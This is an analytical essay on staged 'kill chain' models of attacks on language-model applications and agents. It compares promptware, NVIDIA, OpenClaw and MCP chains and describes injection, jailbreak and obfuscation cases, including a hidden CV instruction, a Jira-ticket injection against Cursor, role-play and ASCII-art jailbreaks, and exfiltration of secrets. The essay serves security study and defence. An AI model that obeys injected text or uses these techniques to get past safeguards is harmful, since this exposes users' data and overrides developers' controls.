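# Phased models of attacks on language models: from first entry through injection and obfuscation to later stages

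## How language models are attacked, and where the idea of phases comes from

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and office software on such models, and since 2022 people have kept finding ways to make these products do things that neither their makers nor their users wanted. Some security researchers describe these attacks as a series of stages. The attacker's text enters the system, overcomes the model's refusals, and leads to further steps that may end in stolen data or in the attack spreading to other people's accounts. The idea comes from network security, where defenders described break-ins as chains of steps long before chatbots were attacked.

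### Instructions, data and the context window

A model works on a limited stretch of text, its context window. In an ordinary product, the window holds the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents the software has fetched. The software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

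Developers can mark where a fetched document begins and ends, and train a model to give the system prompt more weight. Both measures help, but neither creates a boundary that the software enforces. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model only predicts the next token and has no separate channels for "data" and "instructions".

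Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary with attacker text that a model treats as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) uses a translation service as the example. The developer's prompt asks for a French translation, the user submits a sentence telling the model to print a joke instead, and GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, prints the joke. Riley Goodside, who had published the example a day earlier, then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 printed the joke again.

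In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the product will read, without interacting with the product directly. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a request for approval in a CV, and a recruiter's screening model obeys it. The recruiter is both the user and the victim. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that indirect injection scales well for the attacker, because one planted text can reach everyone whose software retrieves it.

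A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, a model trained never to swear can still produce swear words, since its training text was full of them, and a user who gets it to swear has jailbroken it. The translation joke was not a jailbreak, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to refuse jokes. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used list of security risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but Brodt and colleagues treat the two as separate.

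Jailbreaks come in recognisable kinds. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists nine common strategies, and three groups of them matter most for the idea of phases:

- A narrative wrapper is a persona, fiction, game or other invented situation placed around a request. The user who wants swearing asks for a scene in a play in which a pirate captain stubs a toe.
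- A pretext is a false reason set in the real world. The same user claims to be compiling a dictionary of slang. The nearest item on MITRE's list is the claim that compliance is necessary for some important task, such as completing an evaluation.
- Obfuscation changes the form of a text so that checks miss its meaning while the model still reads it. If a filter blocks the word "pineapple", a user can write the word backwards or in Morse code. Attackers have also used translation, euphemism and Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

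Obfuscation is meant to get text past a filter. Related tricks hide text from people, for instance by printing it in the background colour or by using characters that a model reads but a screen does not show. The hidden line in the CV is an example, and its wording can be plain as long as the recruiter never sees it.

### Agents, tools and memory

The effect of an injection depends on what the software around the model can do. A bare chatbot produces only text. An agent is a language model that can call tools, read outside content and act on a user's behalf. A tool is a function of another program, such as searching a calendar or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, so an attacker's text can enter through any result.

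Many agents also have memory, meaning notes or records that the software stores and puts back into the context window in later sessions. An instruction saved in memory can remain there after the conversation that introduced it ends.

David C's rule is to estimate the damage by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For example, a model that only summarises emails may produce a false summary, while one that can also send emails may forward the inbox to a stranger.

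Researchers usually measure attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If a hundred CVs carry a hidden line and the screening model approves thirty of them because of it, the rate is 30%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent tries. The figure also depends on what counts as success. A tester who counts the model's agreement to send an email as success will report a higher rate than one who checks whether the email was sent.

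### The 2011 kill chain

"Kill chain" is a military term. US targeting doctrine breaks an attack on an enemy into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls the whole a chain because a failure at any step interrupts it. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted this idea for defenders. They were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years trying to get into the same networks to steal secrets. The standard practice at the time was to respond after a break-in and patch the flaw that had let the intruder through. They thought this would always be too late against groups that would return the next month and use a different flaw.

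Their model has seven steps, and they matched each with measures that a defender could take.

| Step | What the attacker does | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets and researches them, for example from conference websites and mailing lists | Visitor analytics on the defender's website |
| Weaponization | Packs a remote-access program and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) into a file such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection |
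| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, mostly by email attachment, website or USB stick | Web filtering, or an alert user |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code, through a software flaw or by fooling a person | Patching the flaw |
| Installation | Puts a backdoor on the machine so that access lasts | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel from the machine to an outside server and sends orders through it | Firewall rules |
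| Actions on objectives | Copies out data, damages it, or moves on to other machines | Audit logs and decoy systems |

An intruder has to get through each of the seven steps before the next becomes possible, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain". The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the chance of passing the first step, times the chance of passing the second given the first, and so on through the seventh. If any of these chances is zero, the attack can't succeed. This holds only if the attacker has no way around the blocked step.

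Because the phases occur in order, an analyst can also reason backwards. A defender who finds a backdoor contacting its operator can infer that delivery and exploitation have already succeeded, and can investigate how. Intruders reuse tools because building them costs money. Hutchins and colleagues therefore wanted defenders to record every detail at every step, so that an intruder who improved one part of the attack would still be detected through another.

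Their evidence is a case from March 2009. On 3 March, five people received an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. A second email, about a missile defence conference, came the next day. It had different recipients and a different attachment, but the same sender's address, exploit and backdoor. The third, on 23 March, looked unrelated. It had a new sender, a subject line about celebrities without makeup, and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders, so patching could not have helped. But Lockheed Martin's team stopped this email, which had come through the same network address as the second and carried the same backdoor, set to call the same server.

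The case illustrates the method well but is fairly weak evidence for it, because the defenders chose and described the case themselves, and it concerns a single adversary who was careless about reuse. The method depends on that carelessness, or at least on change being difficult for the attacker, which is one reason to be cautious about applying it to language models. Replacing a backdoor and a server takes an intruder real work, whereas rewording a prompt takes seconds. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

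Network defenders also criticised the kill chain. In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, Engel (2014) objected that six of its seven steps describe getting in, while the seventh, which can last for months and involve thousands of small actions, is shown as a single step. This encourages firms to spend on the perimeter, the boundary between their own network and the outside world, which a determined attacker will eventually get past. The model also assumes malware, so it hardly fits an employee who steals files or an outsider who logs in remotely without planting any software. Engel added that defenders cannot influence the first three steps, which seems too strong for delivery, since the Lockheed Martin team blocked emails at that step. He recommended concentrating on detecting intruders already inside the network. He had founded a company that worked on such detection, but his objection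 to the model's proportions does not depend on that commercial interest.

The kill chain also leads defenders to expect the steps in sequence. CrowdStrike's *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?*, a security company's guide, notes that attackers often skip or combine steps, particularly early on, which leaves less time to catch them. Later models were designed to address this. In 2017 Paul Pols developed a "unified" kill chain with 18 stages, according to Microsoft's guide to the subject. More stages cover more attacks, but any one attack is then less likely to pass through all of them, which makes it harder to defend the claim that every stage is necessary.

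### Catalogues without an order

In 2013 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, began ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do once they are inside a network. It has since grown to cover the whole course of an attack. Its main units are tactics, which are the reasons for an action, such as wanting passwords, and techniques, which are the ways of doing it, such as copying passwords out of a computer's memory. Unlike the stages in Lockheed Martin's model, ATT&CK's tactics have no order and need not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. MITRE regards the two models as complementary, with ATT&CK the more detailed. The part on company networks had 15 tactics and 227 techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

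ATLAS is the counterpart for attacks on AI systems. MITRE builds it from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. According to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, an introduction by the security company Expel, it had 16 tactics and 101 techniques by August 2026. Much of the recent growth concerns language models and agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one joint project with companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and that updates now come monthly.

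ATLAS does not order its tactics, and jailbreaking has no fixed position in it. A jailbreak is one technique that can serve several tactics. An attacker may use it to get around a model's guardrails and extract information, to gain the use of an agent's tools, or to turn the agent into a channel for further commands. A kill chain has to place jailbreaking at a particular stage, so whoever draws the chain is making a claim about what comes before it and what it makes possible.

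A catalogue lists techniques without implying that attacks follow a set order. This avoids the criticism that it is too linear, but a defender who learns that an attack used four techniques still doesn't know which of them the others depended on. MITRE's analysts work out the order when they study particular incidents. For its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, MITRE (2026) matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS, drew the flow of the attack, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely. The resulting order applies to the incidents studied, whereas a kill chain is meant to describe the order of attacks in general.

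### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, which it resembles. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, a visitor can type SQL in the username field and make the database run it, perhaps deleting a whole table. The established fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

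Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such fields, but injection through the data field still worked. Four days after expressing this hope, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought this separation was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

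The name "prompt injection" stuck, and David C sees a danger in it because engineers who know SQL injection expect a similar fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare because developers adopted a fix that removes the underlying flaw. Prompt injection may never have such a fix. David C prefers to compare it to an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and would therefore limit what it can do while confused. One rule David C finds attractive is that a model should have no more privileges than a stranger while it reads that stranger's email.

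Brodt and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the comparison to SQL injection, and go further by proposing a seven-stage "promptware kill chain". They accept that the two kinds of injection share a root cause, the mixing of instructions with input, but argue that the comparison hides how far the damage can reach. SQL injection mostly stays inside a database, while an injected prompt can use whatever permissions and tools the application has. The comparison also suggests a single flaw at the point of entry, which a sufficiently accurate filter would fix. If no such filter will be available, defenders need to know what an attacker does next. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for general readers by the same four researchers, therefore advises defenders to assume that the attacker will get in and to break the chain at a later stage.

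That advice does not strictly need a chain. David C recommends much the same tight limits on what a model may do and close logging of what it did, without setting out a fixed sequence. The case for stages also depends on the claim that attacks follow a regular enough pattern between entry and damage for a defender to know where to interrupt them.

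## What the phased models say, and what they mean by a phase

Between September 2025 and July 2026, at least four groups published stage-by-stage accounts of attacks on systems built around language models, and one group revised its account within a month. In all these accounts, an attack starts with text or tools the attacker controls and ends in some kind of damage, but they differ on much of what happens in between, including the number of stages, their order and what some of the names mean.

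### Five lists of stages

The earliest is *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, a blog post by the chip company NVIDIA, which also makes software for guarding AI applications. The framework has five stages and a loop called "iterate/pivot", in which an attacker who already controls an agent poisons more data, rewrites the agent's goals or sets up a channel for sending it new commands. In the post's one constructed example, a question-answering program searches a database that includes comments from a developer forum, and an attacker posts a comment with a hidden instruction. When another user asks about that topic, the program fetches the comment, and the model follows the instruction and leaks the other documents it was given.

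The promptware chain is meant for applications built on language models in general. Brodt and colleagues posted a five-stage version on 14 January 2026 and a seven-stage version on 10 February. They matched seven attacks to the stages in the first version and 36 in the second.

Two other groups wrote for narrower classes of system. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) drew up a chain of attack stages for a single product, based on 470 security advisories (notices of flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They took five of their six stages from MITRE's ATT&CK and added "context manipulation", in which the attacker corrupts the material the model reasons from.

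Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) studied agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. They extended the promptware chain with two stages before injection. They also specified, but have not yet built, *ChainWatch*, a program to monitor an agent's tool calls.

| | AI Kill Chain (Sept 2025) | Promptware, version 1 (Jan 2026) | Promptware, version 2 (Feb 2026) | OpenClaw kill chain (April 2026 version) | MCP kill chain (July 2026) |
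|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recon | Initial access | Initial access | Initial access | Reconnaissance |
| 2 | Poison | Privilege escalation | Privilege escalation | Context manipulation | Trust building |
| 3 | Hijack | Persistence | Reconnaissance | Execution | Injection |
| 4 | Persist | Lateral movement | Persistence | Credential access | Escalation |
| 5 | Impact | Actions on objective | Command and control | Privilege escalation | Lateral movement |
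| 6 | (loop back: iterate/pivot) | | Lateral movement | Impact | Exfiltration |
| 7 | | | Actions on objective | | |
| Systems | AI-powered applications | Applications built on language models | Applications built on language models | One open-source agent | Agents using MCP tools |
| Evidence | One constructed example | Seven attacks | 36 attacks | 470 notices of flaws | Published attacks, five worked scenarios |

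Little of this evidence is about order. Each advisory records a weakness in a component, so the OpenClaw advisories can show that attackers would find something to exploit at each stage, but not that they go through the stages in sequence. Few of the advisories concern context manipulation, which Suwansathit and colleagues regard as the defining stage. Only 11 of the 470 concern the agent's context window, where context manipulation mainly happens, while 121 concern the gateway, which passes messages between all the other components. NVIDIA's example illustrates the company's chain but can't test it. The promptware chain has the best support of the four, since its developers at least compared it with attacks that other people had designed.

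The chains are also harder to compare than they look in the table, because one name can stand for different events. "Privilege escalation" in the promptware chain means jailbreaking. In the OpenClaw chain, it means gaining more rights on the computer, often by rewriting the rules about which commands the agent may run. In ChainWatch, "escalation" is something a monitor would observe, such as an agent moving from reading data to changing it.

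McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, found that "privilege escalation" was used to mean both getting around a refusal and steering an agent into misusing permissions it already has, and separated the two. The second requires no jailbreak. So when one chain puts privilege escalation second and another puts it fifth, the difference is mostly in how they use the term.

### What changed between the two promptware versions

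In January, Brodt and colleagues treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence and had no reconnaissance stage. In February, they made each a separate stage. They also changed their description of promptware from a class of malware to a class of "malware execution mechanism".

The known attacks looked less complete against the longer list of stages. According to the January paper, several studies had already demonstrated the complete chain, including an attack on Google's assistant in which a calendar invitation carried the attacker's instructions and the assistant ended up streaming video of the victim. The February paper, by the same authors, noted that this same attack had included neither reconnaissance nor command and control. None of the 36 attacks in the longer survey included all seven stages.

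The split was reasonable because an instruction that stays in an agent's memory and always does the same thing is less dangerous than one that makes the agent fetch new instructions, and a defender might stop the second kind by blocking the address the new instructions come from. But the number of stages is a poor measure of how advanced an attack is if dividing one stage into two can change it.

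### Earlier, necessary or just different

Calling something a phase of an attack can mean that it happens before or after other parts, that later parts can't happen without it, or only that it does a different job from the other parts.

Calling a step a phase can mean that it comes at a certain point in the order, that the attack needs it, or that it has a distinct function, and each claim needs its own evidence. Analysts can use timestamped logs to establish the order. To find out whether a step is necessary, someone has to block it and see whether the rest of the attack still works. To identify a step's function, an analyst may only have to read the attacker's text and work out what each part is for. The 2011 kill chain for networks combined all three claims. For example, a backdoor arrives after the exploit has run, depends on the exploit, and has a different function.

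McHugh's own scheme divides an injection into seven components by function alone. Five belong to the text itself: innocent-looking cover material, concealment, a break with the earlier instructions, escalation and the payload, which is what the attacker wants done. The other two are the way in and the way results get back out. One phrase can serve several functions. A switch into another language, for example, may hide an instruction from a filter and at the same time signal to the model that a new task has begun, so that concealment and the break are not separate steps. When McHugh matches these components to the promptware stages, the stages become optional and "need not run in order".

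Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that planting a malicious text and triggering it often happen at different times and in different parts of the system. Their six-stage lifecycle therefore begins with insertion, when the attacker puts the text somewhere, followed by exposure, when the agent encounters it. The next three stages are interpretation, action, and persistence or spread. The sixth is detection and recovery, which the defender carries out. But when they classified 284 individual attacks, they recorded persistence as a property an attack may have, alongside its target and aim, rather than as a stage.

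Because the promptware chain has only one stage for entry, its stages can fall out of order. This happens in an attack on the code editor Cursor that researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated. The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions, and the target company's software copies it into Jira, a system for tracking work. The ticket stays there until a developer asks Cursor's AI assistant to summarise the open tickets. Brodt and colleagues count the wait in Jira as persistence. But they define initial access as the entry of the attacker's text into the context window, which happens only when the developer asks, so persistence comes before initial access.

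NVIDIA's chain works better because it has separate stages for planting the text (poison) and for the model acting on it (hijack). Even so, its constructed example doesn't quite follow the chain's order. NVIDIA calls persistence, the fourth stage, "automatic" in this example because the comment remains in the database and can affect later questions, but the comment has been there since the second stage.

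For a defender, the most important meaning of "phase" is a necessary step, because the advice to break a link in the chain works only if the attacker needs that link. Some stages clearly aren't necessary. In the OpenClaw chain, credential access comes before privilege escalation, but Suwansathit and colleagues define escalation as using stolen credentials or weaknesses in policy, so an attacker who can exploit a policy weakness doesn't need to steal credentials.

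They also describe a malicious add-on written to make the agent tell the user to install a supposedly required program. If the user did so, the attacker gained control of the machine without triggering OpenClaw's checks on the agent's commands. The attack skipped the chain's third stage, in which the agent issues commands for the attacker, because the user installed the program instead.

### What depends on what in the promptware chain

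Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, so they don't claim that every attack goes through the stages in order. Their model only describes how stages depend on one another.

The attacker's text has to reach the model before the model can act on it. Command and control relies on persistence, since something has to keep prompting the agent to fetch new instructions. Both reconnaissance and command and control are optional, and the other steps can happen without persistence.

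Jailbreaking is harder to place because the paper describes it in two ways. In one passage, persistence, spread and the attacker's final goals depend on a successful jailbreak. In another, initial access alone is enough if the text asks for something the model would do anyway. The second description fits the known attacks better. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the injected text used access that Copilot already had, and McHugh classes it primarily as an abuse of existing permissions. An attacker therefore needs privilege escalation only for some requests.

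In the diagram below, each stage depends on the one it branches from.

```
Initial access
 ├── Privilege escalation (needed first where the model
 │                         would refuse a later step)
 ├── Reconnaissance (optional)
 ├── Persistence
 │    └── Command and control (optional)
 ├── Lateral movement
 └── Actions on objective
```

This is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs of stages but not others. A line of seven stages would fix the order of all 21 pairs. Leaving aside jailbreaking's role as a condition, the diagram fixes only seven. Initial access comes before each of the other six stages, and persistence comes before command and control. The remaining 14 pairs can occur in either order or together.

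If an attack used all seven stages, one at a time, a linear chain would allow only one sequence. The diagram allows 360, because the six stages after initial access can be arranged in 720 ways, and the half that put command and control before persistence are ruled out. If the model would refuse every later step without a jailbreak, escalation has to come second, which leaves 60 sequences.

Some stages that the diagram leaves unranked may happen in a single action. When an email worm makes an assistant copy the attacker's text into an outgoing message, the text spreads to a new person (lateral movement) and enters that person's mail archive, where an assistant may retrieve it later (persistence).

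The branch from initial access to persistence holds when the model itself stores the instruction, for example by saving a note in its memory, but not for the Jira ticket, which the model reads only because the ticket was already in storage.

### Whether reconnaissance comes before entry or after it

NVIDIA and ChainWatch put reconnaissance first. The second promptware version puts it third, and Brodt and colleagues present this as a real difference from ordinary malware, whose operators typically study a target before breaking in.

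NVIDIA's recon stage and the promptware version mostly describe different activities. In NVIDIA's stage, a person studies the product by reading the documentation, provoking error messages and working out which outside data will reach the model. In the promptware version, text that has already been injected gets the model to reveal what tools, services and data it can use, and the attack then proceeds based on the answer. A single attack might include both. MITRE's catalogues name them separately, using "reconnaissance" for gathering information to plan an attack and "discovery" for learning about the surroundings of an entry point.

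Even for human attackers, "reconnaissance first" slightly oversimplifies the order of events. In NVIDIA's example, the attacker tries various injections during recon to see which have an effect, so some of the attacker's text reaches the model as a test before the poison stage officially begins. The stages are closer to rounds of trial and error than to a single pass.

In ChainWatch, Narayan and colleagues use "reconnaissance" in yet another sense, to label tool calls that look like exploration, such as a request for a list of available tools. In one of their scenarios, an attacker plants a malicious note in a public code repository, and a developer's coding agent reads it. The agent lists the repositories before it reads the note, and ChainWatch would label that first call reconnaissance. But the attacker had no influence over the agent at that point, and the agent was presumably just doing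 what the developer wanted. The label therefore describes how the call looks to a monitor rather than what the attacker is doing.

The definition of reconnaissance affects what a defender would do. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can use the system, removing revealing details from error messages and watching for people who probe it. These measures do little against injected questions about the model's own tools. When Brodt and colleagues reviewed existing defences against each of their stages, they found none aimed at reconnaissance. NVIDIA's measures don't fill that gap, even though they appear under almost the same heading.

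Reconnaissance after entry is probably unnecessary in many cases. Anyone can buy access to a widely sold assistant and study it, so an attacker may already know what tools a victim's copy has. Reconnaissance should matter more when the target is a company's own agent, with connections that outsiders can't see.

### Where obfuscation belongs

None of the five lists has a stage for obfuscation. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* treats it as a separate technique that includes hiding text from people. An unordered catalogue doesn't need to give obfuscation a position, but a chain does, and the chains put it in several different places.

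Brodt and colleagues discuss encoded text and invisible characters mainly as developments in jailbreaking, which they class as privilege escalation. In the attack on Cursor, the text asked for secret keys under an innocent code name, and they count this disguise as the step that overcame the assistant's safety training. They place other kinds of evasion in other stages. Instructions inside an image, which can pass a filter that only checks text, belong to initial access. In the final stage, a compromised model may encode stolen data to get it past a company's controls on outgoing data.

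In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared the categories in 44 earlier schemes and standards with PIAtlas, their own classification of prompt injections. They list kill-chain stage as one of several incompatible ways people have sorted these attacks. In their comparison, obfuscation is one of the promptware chain's labels under privilege escalation.

PIAtlas classifies how an injected text is constructed and has no stages. It divides what others call obfuscation between delivery and construction. White text on a white page counts as delivery, because the model receives ordinary words that only a human reader misses. Base64 text counts as construction, because the words themselves are encoded. McHugh puts both under concealment, and usually connects concealment with initial access.

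Each of these placements is reasonable for some attacks, because what obfuscation achieves depends on the check it defeats. If an attacker encodes a request that a filter would have blocked in plain form, the encoding gets the text to the model. If there is no filter, and the model would have refused the plain request but complies with the encoded one, the encoding works as a jailbreak. If the model encodes a stolen file, the encoding helps get the data out.

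Obfuscation is therefore a phase only in the sense that it has its own function, and it can serve that function at several points in one attack. A team that organised its defences as if obfuscation were only a part of jailbreaking might test whether encoded requests get past the model's safeguards but never check whether encoded data can leave the system.

### What a flexible chain rules out

A chain that allows stages to be missing, merged or simultaneous is hard to contradict. An attack without persistence can be explained as skipping that stage, and one that carries out two stages in a single sentence as combining them. The 2011 kill chain was easier to contradict, because a successful intrusion that did without one of its seven steps would have counted against it.

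If each of the seven promptware stages can be present or absent, there are 128 combinations. The dependences in the diagram still exclude the 64 without initial access and another 16 with command and control but no persistence, which leaves 48. However, both exclusions are nearly true by definition. For example, an attack that works by giving a model text can't succeed if the model never receives it.

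The link between persistence and command and control is only slightly more informative, because Brodt and colleagues define the terms in a way that makes a counterexample hard to imagine. They don't count remote control as a promptware stage when it runs through a conventional malicious program that the agent was tricked into starting. They also accept persistence that lasts for a single session, as it did in one of the two attacks where they find command and control.

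The authors would probably not mind this, since they offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". It can be useful for that, because a company can go through the stages and ask whether its assistant has a memory, whether it can send messages and what it could damage. But a checklist in any order would prompt the same questions, and this use of the chain gives no reason to expect that an attack seen at one stage will move on to the next.

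A chain can allow exceptions and still be testable. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) studied 12 open-source agents that carry out security tests by attacking computer systems. Their five-stage chain runs from a first foothold in the agent's working environment to control of the operator's machine, with shortcuts that depend on the agent's architecture. Three of the 12 agents have no sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running commands), so an attacker can go straight from the first stage to the last. With a sandbox, the attacker has to escape it first. A defender can use the chain to see when an attacker can skip a stage and what change would prevent that.

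A phased model can also describe the order of stages with probabilities. Narayan and colleagues designed ChainWatch around a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a sequence of unseen states (here, the stages) from what an observer can see (the tool calls). It assigns a probability to each move from one stage to another. Forward moves are meant to be more likely than backward ones, and jumps of more than two stages are meant to be unlikely. The model allows for occasional exceptions to this pattern, but it would be wrong if they were common.

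Two of the authors' five example scenarios contain a jump of three stages, and none passes through all six. The authors chose these scenarios as illustrations, so they give little evidence of how often real attackers jump. The authors have not yet estimated the probabilities from data because they found no suitable collection of labelled attack sessions.

In the diagram of the promptware chain, only the entry and the final action lie on every route to damage. Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the entry will succeed, which leaves the final action as the only place where a block would stop every attack. A block at any stage in between stops only the attacks that need that stage.

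## From entry to compliance: is jailbreaking the step after prompt injection?

Brodt and colleagues find jailbreaking more often than any other stage between entry and damage. They call it "privilege escalation" and record some form of it in 33 of the 36 attacks they survey. If jailbreaking is a separate step after prompt injection, a defender gets a second chance to stop almost every attack, but many of those chances don't exist if it is often just another description of the injection.

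In the promptware model, injection is over once the attacker's text is in the context window. Jailbreaking then overcomes a "safety or capability boundary" that would otherwise block the behaviour, even with the instruction in the window. The case for treating them as successive stages can be put in three steps:

1. Getting text into the context window isn't enough, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests.
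2. The attacker therefore has to do something more, namely overcome the refusal.
3. So injection and jailbreaking are separate stages, and injection comes first.

### Requests that a model has no reason to refuse

Plenty of injected text asks for nothing that a model would refuse. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of blog posts, includes a case from June 2024 that had no attacker. A developer had built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation of one of Willison's programs. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The release notes contained an example command asking a model to play a gerbil. The search returned that passage because nothing else in the documentation was closer to the question, and the model followed the command once it was in the context window.

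A harmful request can be just as unremarkable. In another of Willison's examples, an email contains instructions for a personal assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The assistant's owner might well ask for the same thing, so the email is an attack because someone else sent it.

The same command to delete a file can be legitimate when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a web page. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) builds its definitions around this point. It defines indirect injection as a case where an agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give it, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

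*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) applies the same properties to jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, an authorised user asks for something the agent should refuse in any context, such as help turning a pathogen into a weapon. A model that refuses every such request could still forward the sales figures to a stranger.

The promptware model allows for such requests as an exception, but for agents this is a large exception. People mainly want an email assistant to read private messages and send new ones, and a data thief needs it to do the same things.

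### Ignoring an instruction and refusing it

However, entry alone often fails. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, gave agents access to a computer holding a file of secrets and asked them to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command, written as if from the user, to upload the file. In 100 attempts, most of the models uploaded the file no more than 2% of the time, and one did so 26% of the time.

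So something usually has to happen after the text arrives and before the model obeys it, but the attack need not overcome a refusal. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can resist. It may identify the web page as outside material and ignore any commands in it, or it may recognise a request for secret files as a familiar kind of attack and refuse. They think current models rely mainly on recognising familiar attacks, since people who adapt their attacks often succeed against models that score almost perfectly on standard tests. If so, the low rates in their experiment don't show that the models identified where the command came from.

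These are different obstacles for an attacker. If the model ignores web pages, the attacker's text has to pass for something from a more trusted source. If the model refuses to upload secrets, the attacker has to disguise the request or make it seem acceptable. An injected request therefore works only if it is in the context window, the model takes it as an instruction to follow, and the model doesn't refuse it.

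The promptware stages cover the arrival of the attacker's text and the model's refusal, but they have no clear place for the condition in between, in which the model treats that text as a high-authority instruction that overrides those of the application or user. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis make this condition the core of their definition of injection and treat arrival as only delivery. They define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training. NVIDIA has no separate jailbreaking stage. Its "hijack" stage covers everything from the model reading the text to the model acting on it.

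| What happens | Promptware chain | PIAtlas | NVIDIA's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker puts text where the product will read it | Initial access | Delivery | Poison |
| The text enters the context window | Initial access ends | Delivery | Hijack begins |
| The model takes the text as an instruction to follow | No clear place | Injection | Hijack |
| The model breaks a rule set by the application | Privilege escalation | Injection | Hijack |
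| The model does what its safety training taught it to refuse | Privilege escalation | Jailbreak, and also injection if the text overrides trusted instructions | Hijack |

The biggest disagreement is over the application's own rules. If a user gets a company's support bot to recommend a competitor, Damianakis and Psounis call that an injection and not a jailbreak, because no safety training forbids it. The promptware model classes the same act as privilege escalation if the system prompt explicitly prohibits it, because Brodt and colleagues count restrictions from the system prompt as well as from training.

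This makes the number of stages depend on how the developer worded the prompt. In the 2022 translation example, GPT-3 broke no explicit prohibition when it first printed a joke. Goodside then added a warning that comes closer to an explicit prohibition, and this defense arguably added a stage to the attack.

The same uncertainty affects where Brodt and colleagues place defences. Their defences for initial access include one method of separating instructions from data, while those for privilege escalation include another, which puts the two in different fields. The initial access defences also include a design in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text. This design still lets the attacker's text into the context window but stops it from changing which tools the agent uses.

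NVIDIA's single "hijack" stage avoids these boundary disputes but gives defenders less information. The term could describe an assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's email or one that helps its own user make a weapon, and these problems need different fixes.

### A jailbreak with no application to attack

A user can also jailbreak a model that has no application around it. In a well-known example, the user asks the model to play a much-missed grandmother who used to recite recipes for something dangerous. Damianakis and Psounis point out that if the model has no system prompt, this is a jailbreak without an injection, because there is no trusted instruction to override. Willison reaches the same conclusion from the original meaning of "prompt injection", which requires software that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text.

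Researchers can measure jailbreaks without considering entry. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares a system's responses to a harmful request with its responses after a tester has changed the request, for example by adding role-play or encoding it. A change counts as a jailbreak if it makes the system respond less safely than it did to the original request. The tester has access from the start, so entry doesn't affect the result.

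The promptware model can still include an initial access stage here, since the user's words enter the context window. ArtPrompt, one of the 36 attacks, is an example. It gets harmful content out of a model by drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters. Brodt and colleagues list the drawing as the means of entry and "semantic bypass" as the privilege escalation, although the drawing itself causes the bypass.

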